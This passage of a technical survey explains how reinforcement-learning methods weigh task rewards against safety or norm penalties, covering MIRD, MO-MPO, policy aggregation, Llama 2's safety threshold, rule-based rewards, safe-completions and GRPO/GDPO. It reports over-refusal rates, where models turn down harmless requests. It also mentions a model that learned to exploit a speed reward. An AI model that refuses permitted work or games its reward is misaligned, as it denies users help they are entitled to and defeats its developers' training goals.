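In the test of scale, one input gave 1 point for toast and the other gave between 0.01 and 0.7 points for cake. The best move was to make dough and stop, since dough keeps both options open. Adding the rewards always led to toast. MIRD and MIRD-IF led to toast least often, but they sometimes made the agent do nothing. This can happen when all the simulated trajectories show toast, because the learning step can then assign negative rewards to cake and dough, so the agent avoids making dough. These results are good evidence that MIRD reduces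 the effect of scale, though they come from one kitchen and five runs per setting.

In another test, the criteria conflicted. Both inputs gave 1 point for pasta, but one gave 3 points for cake and the other gave 3 points for toast. MIRD made dough, because neither input would lead to pasta. MIRD-IF kept the flour, because pasta would be best if both 3-point rewards were mistakes. Which choice is right depends on how far the designer trusts the inputs.

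### Why a norm penalty is a poor input

MIRD treats each input as a possible account of everything the person wants. A norm penalty covers only part of that, since an agent that follows it alone has no reason to deliver anything. Suppose the task-only robot makes 10 deliveries a day and trespasses 10 times, while the norm-only robot stands still. A better plan is to keep to the pavement, which allows 9 deliveries and no trespassing. A half-and-half mixture of the two robots' behaviour makes 5 deliveries and trespasses 5 times, and no value of b produces the pavement plan. If each delivery earns 1 point, an agent that maximises the sum of the two rewards chooses the pavement plan at any penalty above 0.1 points per trespass.

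MIRD is better suited to complete rewards, such as two learned from different groups of couriers who all deliver parcels but disagree about gardens. The mixing proportion, b, then reflects how much the designer trusts each group. Krasheninnikov and colleagues draw b from a symmetric distribution, which gives both rewards equal trust on average.

### Limiting how far each reward moves the policy

MO-MPO, the algorithm from *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, also combines behaviour, but does so at every training update. For each reward k, it finds the policy q_k that most improves the expected return while staying within a set distance ε_k of the current policy, measured by average Kullback-Leibler divergence. It then fits the next policy to all the q_k together. Each one has the form

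$$q_k(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q_k(s,a)/\eta_k}$$

and the algorithm chooses the temperature η_k so that q_k uses the allowed distance. Multiplying a reward by 20 multiplies both Q_k and η_k by 20, so the policy stays the same.

In a test with three actions and two rewards, multiplying the first reward by 20 made an agent with fixed weights choose the best action for that reward even when the weights favoured the second. MO-MPO's choices did not change. In another test, a simulated humanoid had to run while saving energy. When the energy penalty was ten times larger, agents with fixed weights no longer ran well, but MO-MPO's agents still did.

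The limits ε_k replace the exchange rate, and their ratio matters most. For small limits, a standard approximation gives η_k ≈ σ_k/√(2ε_k), where σ_k is the typical spread of Q_k across the current policy's actions. This has the effect of dividing each reward by its spread and multiplying it by √(2ε_k). MO-MPO is therefore close to variance voting, and doubling a norm's influence requires quadrupling its limit.

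As with variance voting, one violation therefore offsets more task reward when violations are rare. Here the spread comes from the robot's own current actions, so the norm gets stricter as the robot learns to obey it, even though nobody has decided that trespassing has become worse.

The researchers advise giving the task a higher limit than any penalty, because otherwise the agent may avoid penalties by doing nothing. This advice is reasonable for a penalty on energy use, but giving the task a higher limit than a norm against hurting people is a substantial moral judgment. Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2021) concede in a later paper from the same team, *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning*, that the limits are harder to interpret than weights. Their new algorithm, DiME, puts a weight on each q_k when it fits the next policy. DiME is unaffected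 by reward scale only if the method that produces each q_k is also unaffected.

### Ranking policies by the share they beat

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, wanted to combine the wishes of many people whose rewards have no common scale. They represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies then fill a geometric shape with a volume, and a policy's rank for person i is the share of that volume with no higher return:

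$$F_i(\pi) = \frac{\text{volume of policies with } J_i \le J_i(\pi)}{\text{volume of all policies}}$$

Multiplying a person's reward by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change which policies score lower than others, so it can't change any policy's rank.

A voting rule then uses the ranks to choose a policy. The Borda rule maximizes their sum. The max-quantile rule maximizes the lowest rank, and Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always gives everyone a rank of at least 1/e, or about 37%.

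They tested the rules on an inspector who can check only one of five warehouses at a time. Five people each cared about a different warehouse, and their penalties had random scales. Maximizing the sum of returns gave a Gini index (a measure of inequality) of 0.44, while the max-quantile rule gave 0.02. But before measuring inequality, they rescaled each person's returns to run from 0 to 1. This assumes that the gap between the best and worst policy matters equally to everyone, so the test can't show whether one person has more at stake.

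With volume ranks, the trade-off depends on which policies exist and how much volume each region has. If the delivery robot chooses once between the pavement and the garden, a policy is a probability of trespassing, and all probabilities count equally. If the task reward and the norm penalty get one vote each, the max-quantile rule makes the robot trespass half the time, whatever the penalty. If the simulator lists a second, equivalent garden route, the volume shifts toward trespassing and the trespassing rate rises to 71%.

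In this example, each policy's two ranks add up to 1 under the Borda rule, so every policy ties. Alamdari and colleagues suggest breaking ties by choosing the policy with the highest sum of returns, which would make the result depend on the scale of the rewards again.

### Mixing language models

Developers of language models also combine behaviour through *distillation*, in which a student model learns to imitate the next-word probabilities of one or more teachers. *SMOPD* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) trains one teacher to favour helpfulness and another to favour harmlessness, and the student imitates an equal mixture of the two. If one teacher begins a refusal 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time, the mixture does so half the time. A separate training term, which weights the two rewards equally, also influences the student.

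Other developers assign each task to one teacher. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a student with one teacher for reasoning and agentic tasks and another for helpfulness, safety and conversation. The type of task determines which teacher the student learns from, so the safety teacher may have no direct influence on an agentic task that raises a safety question. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the decisions in such training include which teacher to use, how much weight to give it and how to handle conflicts.

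### The exchange rate a policy implies

One can often infer an exchange rate from a policy. If no other policy does better on one reward without doing worse on the other, the policy is optimal for some weighted sum of the two rewards. If cutting through the garden saves 5 points, a robot that trespasses half the time is optimal only if the penalty for a trespass equals exactly 5 points, because at any other rate one route would always be better.

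The max-quantile rule would give the same policy if the shortcut through the garden saved 5,000 points, which implies a rate of 5,000 points per violation. It would also give that policy if the shortcut saved 5 points by running over a child, which implies that 5 points offset a child's life. An even MIRD mixture does the same when the simulated agents are consistent. Neither method requires a stated exchange rate, but in a choice like this both set the rate equal to the points gained by the violation. To protect the child more than the lawn, a designer would have to change the mixing proportion or the voting rule, and would need to judge how much worse one violation is than the other.

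## Safety and helpfulness scores in training AI assistants

Developers who train a chatbot to be both helpful and safe also have to combine a task reward (a helpfulness score) with a norm penalty (a safety score). Both scores usually come from learned models or from a language model acting as a grader, so neither has a natural unit, whereas in Pac-Man the game fixed the unit of the task reward. Too little weight on safety leads to unsafe answers, and too much leads to *over-refusals*, in which the model turns down harmless requests.

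### One pair of answers under three rules

Suppose a user asks how to set off fireworks from a distance. Answer A gives full technical details and scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety. Answer B explains the general principles and scores 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety.

| Rule | A | B | Preferred | Preferred if helpfulness scores double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the scores | 1.3 | 1.3 | Tie | A (2.2 to 1.8) |
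| Multiply the scores | 0.36 | 0.40 | B | B (0.80 to 0.72) |
| Reject answers with safety below 0.5 | Rejected | 0.5 | B | B |

Doubling the helpfulness scores can change how a weighted sum of helpfulness and safety ranks responses, just as halving the weight on safety would. Multiplying the two scores avoids this, because doubling helpfulness then doubles every product and leaves the ranking unchanged.

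Multiplying the scores still sets an exchange rate between safety and helpfulness, but the rate varies with the answer. Doubling helpfulness offsets halving safety. A small change in safety is worth 2.25 times as much as an equal change in helpfulness for A, and 0.625 times as much for B.

Multiplying scores also requires a meaningful zero. Adding 1 to both safety scores leaves the gap between them unchanged, but the products become 1.26 for A and 0.90 for B, so A wins. Raw scores from a Bradley-Terry model have an arbitrary zero, so multiplying them makes little sense. Some are negative, so two bad scores could multiply to a good one.

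Even with a fixed zero, the result depends on how harshly the grader treats minor violations. A more lenient grader might give A and B safety scores of 0.63 and 0.89, the square roots of the original scores. Perfectly safe answers would still score 1 and the worst would still score 0, but A would now win by 0.57 to 0.45.

### Llama 2's threshold

In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta described a chatbot trained with separate reward models for safety and helpfulness. Raters chose the better of two answers and also said how much better it was, on a four-point scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better." Meta's training loss required a larger gap between the scores when raters saw a larger difference:

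$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The margin m grows with the stated difference, so the scores contain some information about strength of preference that a plain choice between two answers lacks. However, Meta decided how many points each level was worth.

To combine the models, Meta used a switch:

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

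R_s is the safety score and R_h is the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. Only R_s counts if the prompt is risky or the answer falls below the safety threshold. Otherwise, only R_h counts.

This rule doesn't reject unsafe answers outright, so the relative scale of the two scores still matters. Suppose an untagged prompt leads to a dangerous answer with a safety score of 0.14 and a curt but safe refusal with a helpfulness score of 0.05. The rule uses the safety score for the dangerous answer and the helpfulness score for the refusal, so the dangerous answer ranks higher. If the helpfulness model gave the refusal 0.2 instead, the refusal would rank higher.

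After the switch, Meta used the logit function, the inverse of σ, to convert the scores back to an unbounded scale. It then *whitened* them, which normally means giving them a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Whitening balanced the combined reward against the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Because it came after the switch, it could not correct a mismatch between the safety and helpfulness scores.

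On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe answers. If it performed similarly on untagged prompts, nearly half of the unsafe answers to those prompts would still have received their full helpfulness score.

Meta also tested how much safety data to use. It held the number of helpfulness examples at about 900,000 and raised the number of safety examples from zero to about 100,000. Answers to risky prompts became much safer, and the average helpfulness score stayed the same. False refusals increased, but reached only about 0.05% on the ordinary helpfulness test. They were much more common on 210 harmless prompts written to look dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. Meta varied the amount of safety data and not the threshold, so this experiment can't show whether a threshold of 0.15 was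 a good choice.

This kind of threshold applies to each answer separately, whereas Safe RLHF limits average harm across answers, as *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) explains.

### Fitting the weights to a ranking

OpenAI researchers took a different approach a year later. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, kept a reward model trained only on helpfulness and added a term for following written rules:

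$$R_{\text{tot}} = R_{\text{rm}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

R_rm is the helpfulness score. Each φᵢ is a number between 0 and 1, such as a grader model's estimated probability that an answer contains disallowed content, apologizes briefly or judges the user. The weight wᵢ determines how much φᵢ counts.

Mu and colleagues chose the weights by specifying which answers should win. For each of about 6,700 prompts, they generated four answers of different quality. For a request that the model should refuse, the set might include an ideal refusal, two refusals with faults such as a judgmental tone, and an answer containing the disallowed content. The written policy determined their order. The researchers then fitted the weights by minimizing

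$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{tot}}(\text{better})\big)$$

averaged over pairs of answers. The loss for a pair is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1 point.

Suppose the helpfulness model gives bomb instructions 4 points and an ideal refusal 1. The rule-based term must favour the refusal by at least 4 points, of which 3 cancel the helpfulness gap and 1 provides the margin. Multiplying the helpfulness scores by ten would raise the required amount to 31, which refitting the weights would supply. The method estimates a break-even point from the sample answers and adds a small margin.

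Mu and colleagues also used weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero, and chose the strongest setting that didn't increase ranking errors. The fitted penalty is therefore probably not much larger than it needs to be to rank the samples. A ranking shows only that the penalty exceeds the helpfulness gains in those samples, just as a courier's refusal of a 200-point shortcut shows only that the penalty for taking it exceeds 200 points. If the chatbot later finds a harmful answer with a much higher helpfulness score than any of the samples, the penalty may be too small to deter it.

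In the main comparison, members of the research team judged answers without knowing which model had produced them:

| Training | Unsafe answers | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 6.4% | 1.9% |
| Helpfulness data and human safety ratings | 0.0% | 15.3% |
| Helpfulness data and rule-based rewards | 2.7% | 3.0% |

Mu and colleagues preferred the third, rule-based model because it had the highest F1 score, an average that weights avoiding unsafe answers and avoiding over-refusals equally. This weighting is another choice of exchange rate between the two errors. The rule-based model had 2.7 percentage points more unsafe answers than the model trained on human safety ratings, and 12.3 points fewer over-refusals. A developer who thinks one point of unsafe answers is worse than about 4.5 points of over-refusals would prefer the model trained on human ratings.

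The human ratings also set an unintended tradeoff between safety and helpfulness. The first model trained on them refused every harmless request in the evaluation. Safety comparisons made up only 1% of the reward model's data, but too few of them favored a helpful answer over a refusal. The researchers had to add such comparisons before they could use the model as a baseline.

They also tried hand-set weights, from +1 for an ideal answer to −1 for disallowed content, and then tried the same weights multiplied by ten. These tests used a smaller chatbot.

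| Weights | Unsafe answers | Over-refusals | Hard refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 5.5% | 6.3% | 76.7% |
| Set by hand | 3.8% | 9.7% | 2.9% |
| Set by hand, multiplied by 10 | 1.4% | 12.3% | 67.5% |

(The appendix appears to reverse the headings for unsafe answers and over-refusals in these rows. The figures here follow the paper's discussion of them.)

The tenfold increase had its largest effect on style, and the change in over-refusals was within the range of random variation. This makes sense because the rules penalize refusing a harmless request as well as answering a harmful one. Multiplying the whole term by ten gives both penalties more weight relative to the helpfulness score but doesn't change the balance between them. The mix of prompts had a clearer effect on that balance. When Mu and colleagues varied the ratio of prompts the model should refuse to prompts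 it should answer, they found a trade-off between unsafe answers and over-refusals.

### A sum that limits compensation

With a plain sum, a high enough helpfulness score can make up for any safety score. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed transforming the scores first to prevent this. They call an answer "good" on some count, such as harmlessness, if raters would prefer it to a reference answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference answer's score. They train the chatbot on

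$$u = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Adding the logarithms of probabilities gives the logarithm of their product. If judgments on the separate criteria are independent for a given answer, the sum is therefore the log of the probability that the answer is good on every criterion.

In their example, one answer has a 0.9 chance of being good on each of two counts. Another has a 0.45 chance on the first and a 0.99 chance on the second. Adding the raw Bradley-Terry scores produces an exact tie, because the second answer's high score on one count makes up for its low score on the other. The transformed sum is higher for the first answer, whose chance of being good on both counts is 0.81, compared with about 0.45 for the second.

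The transformation limits how much a gain in helpfulness can offset a loss in safety, because log σ can never rise above zero. Consider an answer that matches both references, so each probability is 0.5. Making it more helpful can add at most log 2, or about 0.69, to the total. A fall of about 1.1 points in the raw safety score cancels this gain. Helpfulness cannot make up for any further fall, which reduces the total by nearly 1 per point.

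The fireworks answers show the same limit. If their scores are probabilities of beating the reference, the transformed sum ranks the answers as the product did, with B ahead by 0.40 to 0.36. Doubling the raw helpfulness score behind A's 0.9 raises that probability to about 0.988 but A's product to only 0.395, because the product can never exceed A's safety probability of 0.4. Doubling B's raw helpfulness score changes nothing, since B is exactly at the reference level and its raw score is zero.

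Developers still have to choose the reference answers, and their choice affects the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness much as a trade-off weight would. Lowering the helpfulness reference makes it easier for answers to count as helpful, so training concentrates on harmlessness. Wang and colleagues set the references partly based on which weights worked best in an ordinary weighted sum. In their reinforcement-learning experiment, the best weight on helpfulness was 0.6, so they raised the helpfulness reference from the median score of the starting model's answers to the 75th percentile.

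The transformed sum beat the best weighted sum at every distance from the starting model. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as a win only if it exceeded the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. This measure suits the transformed sum, which is designed to produce answers that are good on both, better than the weighted sum, which lets a high score on one make up for a low score on the other. The result shows that the method works as intended, but not that users would prefer its balance of helpfulness and harmlessness.

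### Multiplying safety and helpfulness

OpenAI used a direct product in *safe-completions*, the safety training for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, wanted to replace training that taught models either to comply fully or to refuse. An earlier model, o3, gave full instructions for igniting a pyrotechnic charge when the request was neutrally worded, and refused when the same request sounded more suspicious. The new reward for safety-related prompts scores the answer itself:

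$$r = h \cdot s$$

Helpfulness h and safety s both run from 0 to 1. A fully compliant answer has s = 1, a severe or definite violation has s = 0, and minor violations fall in between. Since h can't exceed 1, the reward can't exceed s. An answer with a safety score of 0.4 therefore always gets a lower reward than a fully safe one with a helpfulness score of 0.5.

What counts as zero helpfulness matters as much as what counts as zero safety. If a flat refusal had h = 0, it would earn the same reward as dangerous instructions with s = 0, so training would not favor the refusal. The product rule in Al Nahian and colleagues' simulated post office had a similar flaw. Yuan and colleagues avoid this problem by also crediting *indirect helpfulness*, such as explaining a refusal or suggesting a safer alternative.

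They compared safe-completions with refusal training in two otherwise similar models, and also compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3. Human reviewers judged 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour:

| | Answers judged safe | Judged more helpful than the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled test, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled test, safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

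GPT-5 Thinking's remaining unsafe answers were also less harmful than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, an automated grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Unlike a pass-or-fail score, a safety score that distinguishes minor from severe violations rewards a model for making its violations less severe.

GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so the controlled test is better evidence for the method. But that test changed more than the formula, because the safe-completions model also learned from examples of partial answers and redirections before reinforcement learning began. Yuan and colleagues didn't compare the product with a weighted sum of the same two scores, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from multiplying. They mainly report how helpful the safe answers were, rather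 than a separate over-refusal rate.

### What developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Some recent papers still add the scores. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a weighted sum of safety, helpfulness and efficiency, minus a penalty for over-refusal, to train models that handle images and text. The efficiency term rewards asking fewer clarifying questions. In earlier trials, a similar term had discouraged questions exactly when a request was risky, so the new reward makes safety strictly dominant. The safety score is either 0 or 1, and the helpfulness and efficiency terms can't exceed their weights. On a harmful request, a safe answer always scores higher than an unsafe one if the safety weight is larger than the other two combined.

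*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for practitioners, recommends standardizing each reward with GDPO and then giving safety twice the weight of helpfulness, because harmful content is much worse than a mediocre answer. This is a good reason for a larger weight, but it doesn't explain why it should be two rather than twenty. Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025), in *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, assume the weights are known.

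Other developers use different rewards for different prompts, so they don't have to weigh safety against helpfulness within a single answer. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) scores answers to harmful prompts for safety and answers to harmless or ambiguous ones for task completion. This produced a better trade-off than using one preference model for all prompts. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) makes a similar split and passes the helpfulness score through a sigmoid function so that both rewards lie between 0 and 1. *AlphaAlign* (2025) gives above-average answers to harmless prompts a helpfulness bonus but doesn't penalize below-average ones, to avoid interfering with the safety reward. According to *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), training models to reason about whether a request is malicious has only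 partly reduced over-refusal.

When the rewards are split by prompt, the mix of prompts partly replaces the trade-off weight. *Beam Model Technical Report*, for example, describes a pass-or-fail reward in which the model passes by answering a harmless request, or by refusing or redirecting a harmful one. Beam's developer, Reflection, used five harmful requests for every harmless one and gave safety tasks a fixed 5% weight in the reinforcement-learning mix for the safety teacher.

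If a phrase is equally common in harmless and harmful requests, five out of six requests containing it in Beam's mix are harmful, so a model that can't tell them apart scores better by refusing them all. Answering scores better only if the phrase is more than five times as common in harmless requests as in harmful ones. If passes and failures count equally for both types of request, the ratio has the same effect as using an even mix and penalizing an unsafe answer five times as heavily as an over-refusal. Reflection also dropped tasks that the model already handled reliably, which may have changed the effective ratio. In its account of the safety training, Reflection doesn't explain why it chose either 1:5 or 5%.

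During reinforcement learning, the safety teacher's refusal rate on harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, while its rate of answering harmless ones fell by 10.5%. Distillation into the final model then reversed much of this, with changes of −4.4% and +9.9%, so the final trade-off also depended on this later stage. The released model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and answers 81.5% of harmless ones.

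The balance also depended on model size. In an earlier version, Reflection increased the teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters without changing the data or the training recipe. Over-refusals fell by 48.7% in relative terms, and the pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1%. So outsiders can't tell from a published ratio of prompts how the trained model will balance safety and helpfulness.

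OpenAI's disclosures leave out different details. Mu and colleagues released their code, but they describe the content policy in their paper as a simplified example, not a real one. Yuan and colleagues published the formula behind GPT-5's safe-completions, but their main text gives no numerical scale for minor violations and doesn't state what share of training the safety prompts made up. The system card for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reports a preference for responses that both comply with policy and are more helpful. Yuan and colleagues read this as balancing helpfulness and harm implicitly, without a formula. If so, judgments about which response is better determine how much harm counts against helpfulness, and there may be no single weight to publish.

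## GRPO and GDPO: standardizing each reward within a group of answers

Before helpfulness and safety scores change a language model, the training algorithm usually compares several answers to the same prompt and rescales their scores by how much they differ. If it rescales each kind of score separately, the size of a pass/fail norm penalty no longer matters, and the penalty's effect depends on how many answers in the group break the norm.

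### From scores to advantages

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, samples a group of answers to each prompt. Developers who use several rewards usually add them up first. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean total from each answer's total R_j and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

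The result is the answer's *advantage*. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

In January 2026, researchers at NVIDIA reversed the order. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, standardize each reward r_k within the group and add the results afterwards:

$$A_j = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,j} - \mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}$$

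GDPO then standardizes these sums over the whole batch of prompts. This divides every advantage in the batch by the same number, so it doesn't change the balance between the rewards.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two answers and two pass/fail rewards worth 1 point each:

| Totals of the two answers | GRPO | GRPO without the division | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.5, +0.5 | −0.71, +0.71 |
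| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1, +1 | −1.41, +1.41 |

Under GRPO, an answer that earns both rewards gets no more credit than an answer that earns only one. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two answers, dividing by the standard deviation preserves only which answer scored higher.

GDPO's value is larger in the second row because the better answer won more rewards, not because it earned more points. If the 2 points had come from a single reward, GDPO would have given −0.71 and +0.71 again. For two answers, GDPO therefore works like a vote in which each reward counts toward the answer that does better on it. If one answer does better on the task reward and the other on the norm penalty, the votes cancel at equal weights, however large the difference on either one. Normalizing within a single trolley decision had the same effect.

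### Should equal totals count equally?

Liu and colleagues also object that GRPO gives the same advantage to answers that reach the same total reward in different ways. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that this always happens when the rewards are added first, and that standardizing each reward separately generally avoids it.

But a developer who has deliberately chosen an exchange rate would want equal totals to count equally. If 5 task points offset one violation, an answer that gains 5 points through one violation should tie with an answer that does neither. GRPO preserves this tie, but GDPO usually breaks it, and which answer it favors depends on the other answers in the group. Suppose two rewards are worth the same, and one of four answers earns only the first reward, two earn only the second, and the last earns neither. GRPO gives the first three answers equal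 scores, while GDPO gives 0.63 to the answer with the rarer reward and 0.37 to each of the other two.

With equal weights, GDPO gives every answer zero advantage in one of Liu and colleagues' examples, although they state that the advantages are nonzero. Two of the three answers earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second, so the two standardized rewards are exact opposites and cancel.

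### Tool calls, mathematics and code

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on three kinds of task. In the first, small Qwen2.5 models learned to call software tools, with one reward for the right call and another for the right format. In the second, three models solved mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (word fragments). The third was programming, with rewards for passing tests, for short solutions that passed every test, and for code that ran without errors. In the table, AIME is a mathematics competition for strong school students, and CodeContests is a set of programming problems.

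| Task and model | Success, GRPO | Success, GDPO | Format or length rule broken, GRPO | Format or length rule broken, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30.2% | 32.8% | 23.7% | 19.3% |
| Tool calls, Qwen2.5-3B | 39.2% | 40.9% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 23.1% | 29.4% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-7B | 50.2% | 53.1% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| AIME, Qwen3-4B | 54.6% | 56.9% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
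| CodeContests, DeepSeek-R1-7B | 65.6% | 65.6% | 19.3% | 15.8% |

GDPO did at least as well as GRPO in every row, although GRPO was slightly more accurate in a few other comparisons. Both methods lowered the models' accuracy on AIME, but GDPO lowered it less. Before training, the models had solved 29.8%, 55.4% and 63.7% of the AIME problems but had usually exceeded the length limit.

In the tool-calling test, the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1. A plain sum therefore gave correctness up to six times the influence of format, while GDPO evened out their influence. Liu and colleagues didn't test GRPO with the two ranges matched, so some of GDPO's advantage may come from a better weight on format rather than the order of the steps. When they removed the division by the standard deviation from GRPO, the 1.5B model never produced the right format.

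Other teams have mostly found gains from GDPO too, though the sizes vary. In *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026) reran the tool-calling test on a newer benchmark, where GDPO raised the 1.5B model's format compliance from 81% to 97% and its accuracy from 48.5% to 50.4%. In *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, a partly overlapping team, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), found gains of 2.0 and 0.6 points on database queries. On following written instructions, the gains were 0.3 points or less, smaller than the variation between training runs.

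*Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (Zhu, Su and Liu, 2026) uses the same per-reward standardization under another name and reports gains of 0.4 to 2.1 points in recognizing aircraft, flowers and cars. In image generation, *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) uses GDPO to combine a prompt-following score with a human-preference score. The prompt-following score rose by 10.5% and the preference score by 3.5%, whereas training on either score alone had lowered the other.

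### When lowering a weight changes little

In the mathematics test, the models learned to give shorter answers within about 100 training steps, and at first they got fewer answers right. Liu and colleagues tried to put correctness first by lowering the weight on the length reward. They then tried a conditional length reward, which an answer earns only if it is also correct. The table gives GDPO's results on AIME for DeepSeek-R1-7B, which exceeded the length limit in 85.6% of its answers before training.

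| Weight on length | Accuracy, plain reward | Too long, plain reward | Accuracy, conditional reward | Too long, conditional reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.1% | 0.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 54.4% | 1.5% | 56.0% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 53.8% | 0.8% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 54.7% | 3.9% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

With the plain reward, nearly all answers stayed under the length limit even when the length reward had a quarter of its original weight. Liu and colleagues say this is because a model will pursue a much easier reward almost regardless of its weight. The break-even weight is also zero when a model can shorten an answer without making it wrong.

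Under GDPO, standardization is a second reason that lowering the weight had little effect. As overly long answers become rarer, the penalty on each one grows, which offsets the lower weight. If only one of 16 answers is too long, its standardized length score is −3.75. A weight of 0.25 reduces this to −0.94, about the same as the score at full weight when half the answers are too long. This can't be the whole explanation, because lowering the weight had little effect under GRPO either.

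The conditional reward changes which answers tie. At equal weights, the plain sum gives 1 point each to a long correct answer and a short wrong one, while the conditional reward gives the wrong answer nothing. Liu and colleagues report that changing the weights then had a more predictable effect, although on AIME nearly all of the change came between weights of 1 and 0.75.

Applying this to a norm requires deciding which reward depends on the other. Liu and colleagues advise making the easy reward conditional on the hard one. A chatbot can easily be safe by refusing everything, so under their advice it would earn the safety reward only for helpful answers. But the harder reward isn't always the more important one. A developer who cares more about safety would do the opposite and reward helpfulness only in safe answers, as the thresholds in assistant training roughly do.

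### Rarity counts and seriousness does not

Liu and colleagues don't apply their formula to a norm penalty. The following figures are a calculation from it, with no published source. Suppose a norm model scores an answer −1 if it violates the norm and 0 otherwise. If v of the G answers in a group violate, the standardized scores are

$$A_{\text{violate}} = -\sqrt{\frac{G-1}{G}\cdot\frac{G-v}{v}}, \qquad A_{\text{comply}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-1}{G}\cdot\frac{v}{G-v}}$$

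For a group of 16:

| Answers that violate | Score of each violator | Score of each complier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.75 | +0.25 | 4.00 |
| 4 | −1.68 | +0.56 | 2.24 |
| 8 | −0.97 | +0.97 | 1.94 |
| 15 | −0.25 | +3.75 | 4.00 |
| 16 | 0 | none | none |

Changing the penalty from −1 to −100 doesn't affect the values in this table, because the standard deviation also grows a hundredfold. An answer gets −3.75 if it is the only one in its group that contains a mild insult, and also if it is the only one in its group that explains how to make a nerve agent. If half the answers in the group explained how to make the nerve agent, each would get only −0.97, about a quarter of the value for the single insult.

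*Beyond Variance* (2026) similarly concludes that, after group standardization, the group's success rate determines the advantages, and the size of the penalty for wrong answers mostly affects rounding and other numerical details.

The exchange rate depends on how common violations are, as it does with variance voting, but here it changes from one group to the next. A weight on the penalty changes the rate only if the developer applies it after standardization, because standardization cancels any weight applied before it.

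Graded penalties preserve some information about how serious a violation is, but only relative to other answers in the same group. Suppose one answer scores −100, another −1 and the other fourteen 0. After standardization, the serious violation has an advantage of −3.75, the mild violation +0.21 and each compliant answer +0.25. The mild violation therefore gets a positive advantage, almost as large as the one for full compliance.

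When every answer in a group violates the norm, the norm provides no signal, and the task reward alone determines what the model learns. If all 16 answers to a request for bomb instructions comply, a helpfulness reward will favour the clearest instructions. GRPO has the same problem, since subtracting the group's mean removes any penalty that all the answers share. Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) encountered it in *LightningRL* when they trained a model to be both accurate and fast. In groups with no correct answer, speed was the only thing left to reward, and the model often learned to exploit the speed reward. They now discard those groups. Discarding groups in which every answer violates a norm would likewise stop the model from learning to violate it more skilfully, but the model would learn nothing from the prompts on which it always violates the norm.

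### How much the norm counts across a batch

Standardizing penalizes a rare violation strongly when it occurs, but most groups contain no violation. Zheng and colleagues measured a reward's total signal by adding up its squared standardized scores. Every group in which a reward varies contributes the same amount, G − 1, so a reward's share of the signal depends only on how many groups it varies in.

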